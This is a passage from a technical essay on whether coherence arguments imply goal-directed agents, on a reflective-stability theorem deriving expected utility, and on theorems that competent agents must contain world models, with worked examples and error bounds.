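Shah's own objection concerns utilities instead of priors. For any policy, one can define a utility function that gives 1 point whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes after its history so far, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 point at every step, the maximum possible, so the policy maximises this utility. Even a robot whose motors follow a random number generator perfectly maximises a utility function of this kind, because the function rewards whatever the robot did.

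We used almost the same construction to show that every computable policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, except that the reward for following the policy came from the environment instead of the agent's own goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) likewise notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour when applied to histories of actions.

Shah concludes that coherence arguments don't show that a capable agent will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, such as acquiring resources to bring about some future state. One reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts his argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence constrains an agent's behaviour together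 with its internal preferences and beliefs. Coherence might therefore make goal-directed behaviour more likely without ruling out any particular behaviour.

Others reply that training gives a reason to expect goal-directed agents. Reinforcement learning usually scores agents by what they achieve, so it should weed out an agent that values going round in circles enough to pay for it. Shah accepts that there may be good reasons of this kind, but argues that they come from how people build and train agents, not from any coherence theorem.

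The same freedom affects money pumps. Wolfgang Schwarz observes in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* that an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about. If the man with the pizza cares about how he got his slice, the mushroom slice he ends up with isn't the same outcome as the one he started with. He may have paid a penny for three swaps he enjoyed. To call this a loss, we first have to assume that he cares only about pizza and money.

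### Choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, an essay from April 2026, criticises the complete class theorem for assuming a utility function and instead derives one from two axioms. In its setting, an agent faces a numbered list of actions. Each action leads to a lottery, which assigns known probabilities to a finite set of outcomes.

- Consequentialism: the agent's choice, which may be random, depends only on the list of lotteries.
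- Reflective stability: the agent sometimes has to appoint a successor before it knows which list the successor will face. If some candidate would bring about the same lottery as the agent itself on every possible list, the agent's appointment must have the same overall result as appointing that candidate.

Suppose an agent always picks the action with an expected value closest to 12. This satisfies consequentialism. Now suppose the agent must appoint a successor, which will face one of two lists with equal probability, and each list offers a choice between values of 10 and 15. The agent would take 10 from both lists. But a candidate who takes 10 from one list and 15 from the other averages 12.5, which is closer to 12. The agent therefore appoints that candidate instead of one like itself, which violates reflective stability.

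A rock that always takes the first action on the list also fails, because it appoints the first candidate even when only the second is like it. So this theorem, unlike the complete class theorem over all computable environments, distinguishes a rock from a utility maximiser.

The main step of the proof compares two appointments. Suppose the agent chooses lottery L₁ from one list and L₂ from another, but could have shifted its choice by some amount d on the first list and by −d on the second. For example, d might move 10 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. In each appointment, the successor faces one of two lists, each with probability one half. The second appointment replaces the second list with one on which every action leads to L₂ − d.

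| | First candidate's lotteries | Second candidate's lotteries | Candidate like the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First appointment | L₁ and L₂ | L₁ and L₂ − d | first |
| Second appointment | L₁ + d and L₂ − d | L₁ and L₂ − d | second |

In both appointments, the first candidate's average is ½L₁ + ½L₂ and the second's is ½L₁ + ½L₂ − ½d. The agent faces the same choice twice, so by consequentialism it must choose the same way. But reflective stability requires it to appoint the first candidate in one case and the second in the other. The agent therefore can't have both shifts available.

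So no two of the directions in which the agent could have moved, but didn't, are opposite. The essay shows that these directions form a convex set, so a flat surface separates them from their opposites. The normal to this surface gives each outcome a utility, just as the normal in the complete class theorem gave each environment a probability. The agent always maximises the expected value of that utility. If two lotteries tie, a second utility function breaks the tie, then a third if necessary. Conversely, every agent that maximises expected utility in this way is reflectively stable.

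The theorem takes as given the probabilities in the lotteries and the chances of facing each list. It therefore constrains how an agent combines probabilities with utilities, but not where the probabilities should come from. Two AIXIs with different universal priors would assign different lotteries to the same action. Each could still maximise expected utility, so the theorem rules out neither, even if one of the priors is dogmatic.

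Its first axiom also assumes much of what Thornley and Shah dispute. An agent that follows Thornley's rule chooses between B and A− differently depending on whether it has already turned down A, so it isn't a consequentialist in this sense. Since any action must be able to lead to any outcome, an outcome can't include the action that produced it. This blocks Shah's construction, but it also excludes someone who likes climbing mountains for its own sake, if we count climbing as an action.

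The essay acknowledges that real agents don't choose successors any more often than they meet money pumps. It expresses the hope that something similar applies to thinking, because an agent that settles on a plan is in a way choosing how its future self will act. But it lists reasons for doubt. For example, thinking can improve an agent's predictions, whereas in the theorem the probabilities don't depend on which successor the agent picks.

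### What a defender can keep

The argument becomes informative if we fix in advance what the agent is trying to get. If we know that Robert wants to save lives, we can check his budget for waste and predict that a better administrator would waste less. Wentworth points out that every system is undominated with respect to some invented objective, but not every system is undominated with respect to money or energy. He expects a useful theorem to be about agents that affect things far away in space or time, because an agent concerned only with the immediate effects of its actions is hardly constrained.

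Schwarz suggests fixing the goal only to test decision rules. If one correct rule turns any beliefs and desires into choices, it must work for someone who cares only about money, so we can reject any candidate that leads that person into an avoidable loss. He hopes to show that every remaining rule agrees with expected utility about this person's choices among monetary lotteries. Expected utility would then be the simplest general rule that passes the test, which is a reason to accept it but not a proof. Like the theorem about successors, this argument takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given.

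To learn anything about an agent's prior, we also have to limit the environments. Suppose a sign points left or right to a reward and is known to be correct nine times in ten. We can predict that a capable agent that wants the reward won't go the opposite way. If the agent follows the sign, its behaviour fits any prior that gives the reward a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being on the left. If it also follows a sign that is right only six times in ten, the range shrinks to between 40 and 60 per cent. With enough choices like these, we could work out its prior quite precisely. But if the agent always goes left, even when the more reliable sign points right, its behaviour fits any prior that gives the left side at least 90 per cent.

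## What can be inferred from an agent's competence

Even a rock can meet the premise of the argument from undominated behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that an agent can achieve many different goals in its environment, and proves that the agent's choices reveal the probabilities that govern that environment. The theorem uses no prior and doesn't assume that the agent is rational.

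### Goals and failure rates

The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can see, and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed transition probability. The agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. The agent receives a goal rather than a reward signal, and it either achieves the goal or fails.

A simple goal is to reach some state, or take some action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, whose length is called its depth, and an "or" can join several sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

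An agent has failure rate δ for goals up to depth n if it achieves each of them at least 1 − δ times as often as the best policy would. Suppose a robot can attempt a repair, which works 30 per cent of the time, or look for an engineer, which works 80 per cent of the time. With δ = 0.1, the robot must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time, so it has to look for the engineer. We can therefore infer from its choice which option is more likely to work.

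### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

The proof uses goals for which this comparison depends on a single transition probability. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 when the robot pushes it, and the robot can achieve its goal in either of two ways:

- step left first, and then have at most k of its next ten pushes open the door
- step right first, and then have more than k of them open it

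The robot may take any amount of time to return to the door between pushes, and it can't influence how many pushes work, so its only real decision is the first step.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

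Someone who knows nothing about the door can offer the robot this goal for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, see it switch from right to left at k = 3, and conclude that the door opens about three times in ten. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because even in the closest case, k = 2, the wrong choice succeeds only 62 per cent as often as the right one.

More attempts locate the probability more precisely. Each attempt consists of two sub-goals (push the door, get the specified result) and the first step adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For a transition with probability P, the error of the estimate is at most

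√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.075 for n = 101 and 0.024 for n = 1,001. Even if an agent succeeds a tenth as often as the best policy (δ = 0.9), we can infer the probability from its choices to within 0.071 at n = 1,001. When k is far from the typical number of openings, one option is almost certain to work and the other is almost certain to fail, so even a bad agent must choose correctly.

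The bound is weak for rare events. For P = 0.001, n = 1,001 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is 0.0015, more than P itself, so the agent may act as if the event never happens. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent need not learn the least likely transitions.

They describe the result as showing that the agent contains a world model, meaning that its policy determines the transition probabilities. In this sense, a robot that stored the right first step for every goal in a huge table would also contain a world model. The theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with a model. Similarly, the statistician who had memorised a rule for the urns made choices that fitted a prior without using one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the same point about a related theorem on causal models. That theorem leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.

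### Recovering a model from agents that have one

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and then estimated every transition probability from the agents' choices. The average errors were:

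| Depth setting of the goals | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The estimates were still good for agents with a low average failure rate.

However, these agents worked by estimating a model from their training data and planning with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can extract, from choices alone, a model that is known to be there. It gives no evidence that agents built without a model acquire one. The limits of the agents' models probably also explain why goals deeper than 100 hardly helped. After 500 steps of training, an agent has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action only about five times, and more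 queries can't recover information that its model lacks.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for all goals about the very next state even though its policy gives no bound on any individual transition probability. Such an agent only has to know which action is best. If it pushes a door rather than pulling it, we can infer that pushing works at least as often as pulling, but both might work once in a hundred tries or 99 times in a hundred.

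An agent with a single long-term goal reveals somewhat more. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that its optimal policy carries s·log m bits of information about an environment with s states and m actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, or less than half a bit per state-action pair. This result needs a prior, because mutual information is defined only relative to a probability distribution over environments. It is also the most information a policy of this size could carry, and the policy carries that much only if every policy is equally likely to be optimal.

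### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

The original proof covers deterministic agents that see the true state. Cifuentes (2026) removes both restrictions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

If an agent randomises, its failure rate has to be below one half for its competence to be informative. A robot that tosses a coin for its first step and then does its best succeeds half the time, whatever k is. That is at least half as often as the best policy, yet its success reveals nothing about the door. When the failure rate is below one half, the agent has to favour the better option whenever it is sufficiently better than the other. The guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of about 0.12 at depth 101 and 0.032 at depth 1,001.

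The extension to hidden states is a weaker result than it sounds, because an agent can succeed without keeping track of the state. Given unlimited time, a blindfolded robot wandering at random will push the door ten times. The number of openings has the same distribution as before, so the robot needs to know the door's probability only for its first step, and it may achieve the goal without ever noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if slowness were penalized, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal. The result does fail if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state, because an agent that sees nothing then needs no knowledge of its environment.

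Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Each earlier goal combines a very large number of sequences, one for each order in which the pushes could succeed or fail. Each new goal combines only two, such as "one opening" or "four failures in a row". If the door opens with probability 0.3, the probability of four failures in a row is 0.24 and the probability of three is 0.34. An optimal robot therefore prefers one opening to four failures, but three failures to one opening. From these two choices, we can infer that the probability of the door opening is between 0.276 and 0.318. Richens and colleagues had used goals of this type in their experiments. Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than in the original bound.

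### Why no prior appears

The criteria in earlier sections measure an agent's performance over many possible environments, so the weights on those environments mattered. This section considers only the environment the agent is in, and the failure rate compares the agent with the best policy for that environment.

The premise also excludes most policies. A robot that always steps left is undominated when all computable environments count, but for k = 0 it succeeds only 3 per cent of the time, although 97 per cent is possible. Richens and colleagues contrast their premise with the axioms of Leonard Savage, who showed that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if it had beliefs and utilities. One may be able to fit beliefs to an agent that acts at random, but this doesn't mean it has learned anything about its environment. They add that competence can be measured. They make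 a similar complaint about the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which is often quoted as proof that every successful controller models what it controls. A policy that takes the same action in every state can count as a model by that theorem's standard.

The same questions can recover what an agent believes, if we assume that it is competent judged by its own beliefs. A robot convinced that the door opens nine times in ten will switch at k = 9. But for k = 5 it steps right and succeeds 5 per cent of the time, whereas stepping left would have succeeded 95 per cent of the time. We can infer that the recovered model is accurate only if the agent succeeds in the real environment.

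This approach avoids the prior by starting after the agent has learned. The first step commits the robot before it has pushed the door in pursuit of the goal. A newly built Bayesian robot that considers all values of the door's probability equally likely would switch at k = 5 and fail the test. It could become competent with practice, and the theorem would then apply to it, as it would to a robot that had learned another way or had the answers built in. We can't tell from the theorem which of these robots updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, or what prior it started with.

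### What competence in one environment leaves open

The theorem assumes that there are no traps, much as the regret guarantees assumed recoverability. It also applies only to the environment as it is. If someone repairs the door so that it opens eight times in ten, we can't infer from the theorem whether the robot will notice. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) describes an earlier theorem about such changes, which Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024. They showed that an agent with low regret across a family of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model.

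Achieving goals when the environment changes takes more knowledge than achieving many goals in a fixed environment. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp and a buzzer together. While the setup stays the same, an agent needs to know only that both come on. If someone removes the lamp, the agent also needs to know whether the lamp's circuit drives the buzzer or the other way round, so that it can predict whether the buzzer will still sound.

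### How much competence is realistic

A low failure rate on every deep goal is a very strong requirement. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic agents that choose based only on the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

If losses multiply, an agent that does 99 per cent as well as possible on each sub-goal does only 37 per cent as well as possible on a chain of 100. To keep its failure rate at 0.1 over 1,001 sub-goals, its chance of success on each could fall short of the best possible by only about one part in 10,000. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues' theorem, because they fix the depth in advance, and their proof needs only n goals for each transition. But it does mean that a real agent is unlikely to have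 a uniform failure rate over all deep goals.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals that depend on that transition alone. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, their error bound is 0.037 for n = 100, and no larger n brings it below 0.031. Their procedure also takes the true probability as an input. It can confirm that an agent knows something the examiner already knows, which is useful for testing a robot before deployment but not for learning about an unfamiliar environment.

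### Average competence brings back a weighting

A more realistic premise is that the agent does well on average, as in the experiments. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves theorems from this premise, including for agents that randomise and environments with hidden states. In the main setting, the agent bets on whether some future observation will follow if it carries out a given plan. Regret is the gap between the agent's chance of winning and the best attainable chance, as a fraction of the best attainable chance.

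A bet is clear-cut here if the better side wins at least 75 per cent of the time. If the agent's average regret is 0.02 and half of all bets are clear-cut, the theorem implies that the agent picks the wrong side in at most 6 per cent of the clear-cut ones. If only one bet in a hundred is clear-cut, the same formula gives an upper limit of 300 per cent, so the agent could get every clear-cut bet wrong and still have a low average regret.

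This argument also applies to memory. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite clear-cut bets, an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must often bet wrongly after at least one. But the agent can safely forget the difference if such bets rarely come up, so what it needs to remember depends on its tasks. In Nayebi's words, "necessity is task-relative".

An average over tasks requires weights, as an average over environments does. If we count each task as a separate environment and tell the agent which one it faces, the weights on tasks are a prior, and average success is value under that prior. Two examiners with different weights can disagree about whether an agent is competent. But they can publish their weights and measure the agent's average success, whereas nobody can test an agent in all computable environments.

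Training has a similar effect if it rewards average success. If one training task in 10,000 involves a lift, a robot that fails all such tasks adds only 0.0001 to its average failure rate, so training puts little pressure on it to learn how lifts work. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) likewise proves only that agents which carry out instructions must have a partial model, limited to the states and actions that matter for those instructions.

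### The learner's own bias

An agent's performance on its training tasks doesn't determine what it will do on a new one. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a model of evolution in which creatures are tested on the numbers 4, 8 and 11. They give two rules that return all three numbers unchanged. One returns every number unchanged, while the other computes x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 and takes the remainder after division by 19. For the input 0, the first rule gives 0 and the second gives 9. Two systems that had learned these rules would both have perfect training records, so only a learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules to others that fit equally well, can determine which rule it learns.

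A learner can acquire part of this bias from earlier tasks, as when a language model learns during training how to pick up new patterns from a prompt. But the no-free-lunch argument applies to learning from earlier tasks too, so some of the bias must come from outside the data.

Many methods that generalise badly can represent almost any function, so this ability alone doesn't explain why neural networks generalise well. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a finding by Gon Buzaglo and others (2024) that, in a wide network, a disproportionately large share of the possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. If we pick settings at random until one fits the data, we are therefore likely to get a fairly simple function. We don't yet know whether this bias towards simple functions extends to all short programs, or how practical training methods affect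 it.

In another experiment, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained a network on sequences produced by random programs, and it learned to approximate Solomonoff's method of prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the training data alone can't explain its success on new sequences, so the network must already have had a suitable bias. They treat this and similar results as preliminary evidence that modern AI systems roughly approximate universal induction.

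If so, trained systems have something like a universal prior that nobody wrote down. It depends on the network's design and the training method as well as the data, and developers choose the design and method largely because they worked on earlier problems. The evidence is mostly about prediction, and an agent with a dogmatic prior can predict well and still act badly.
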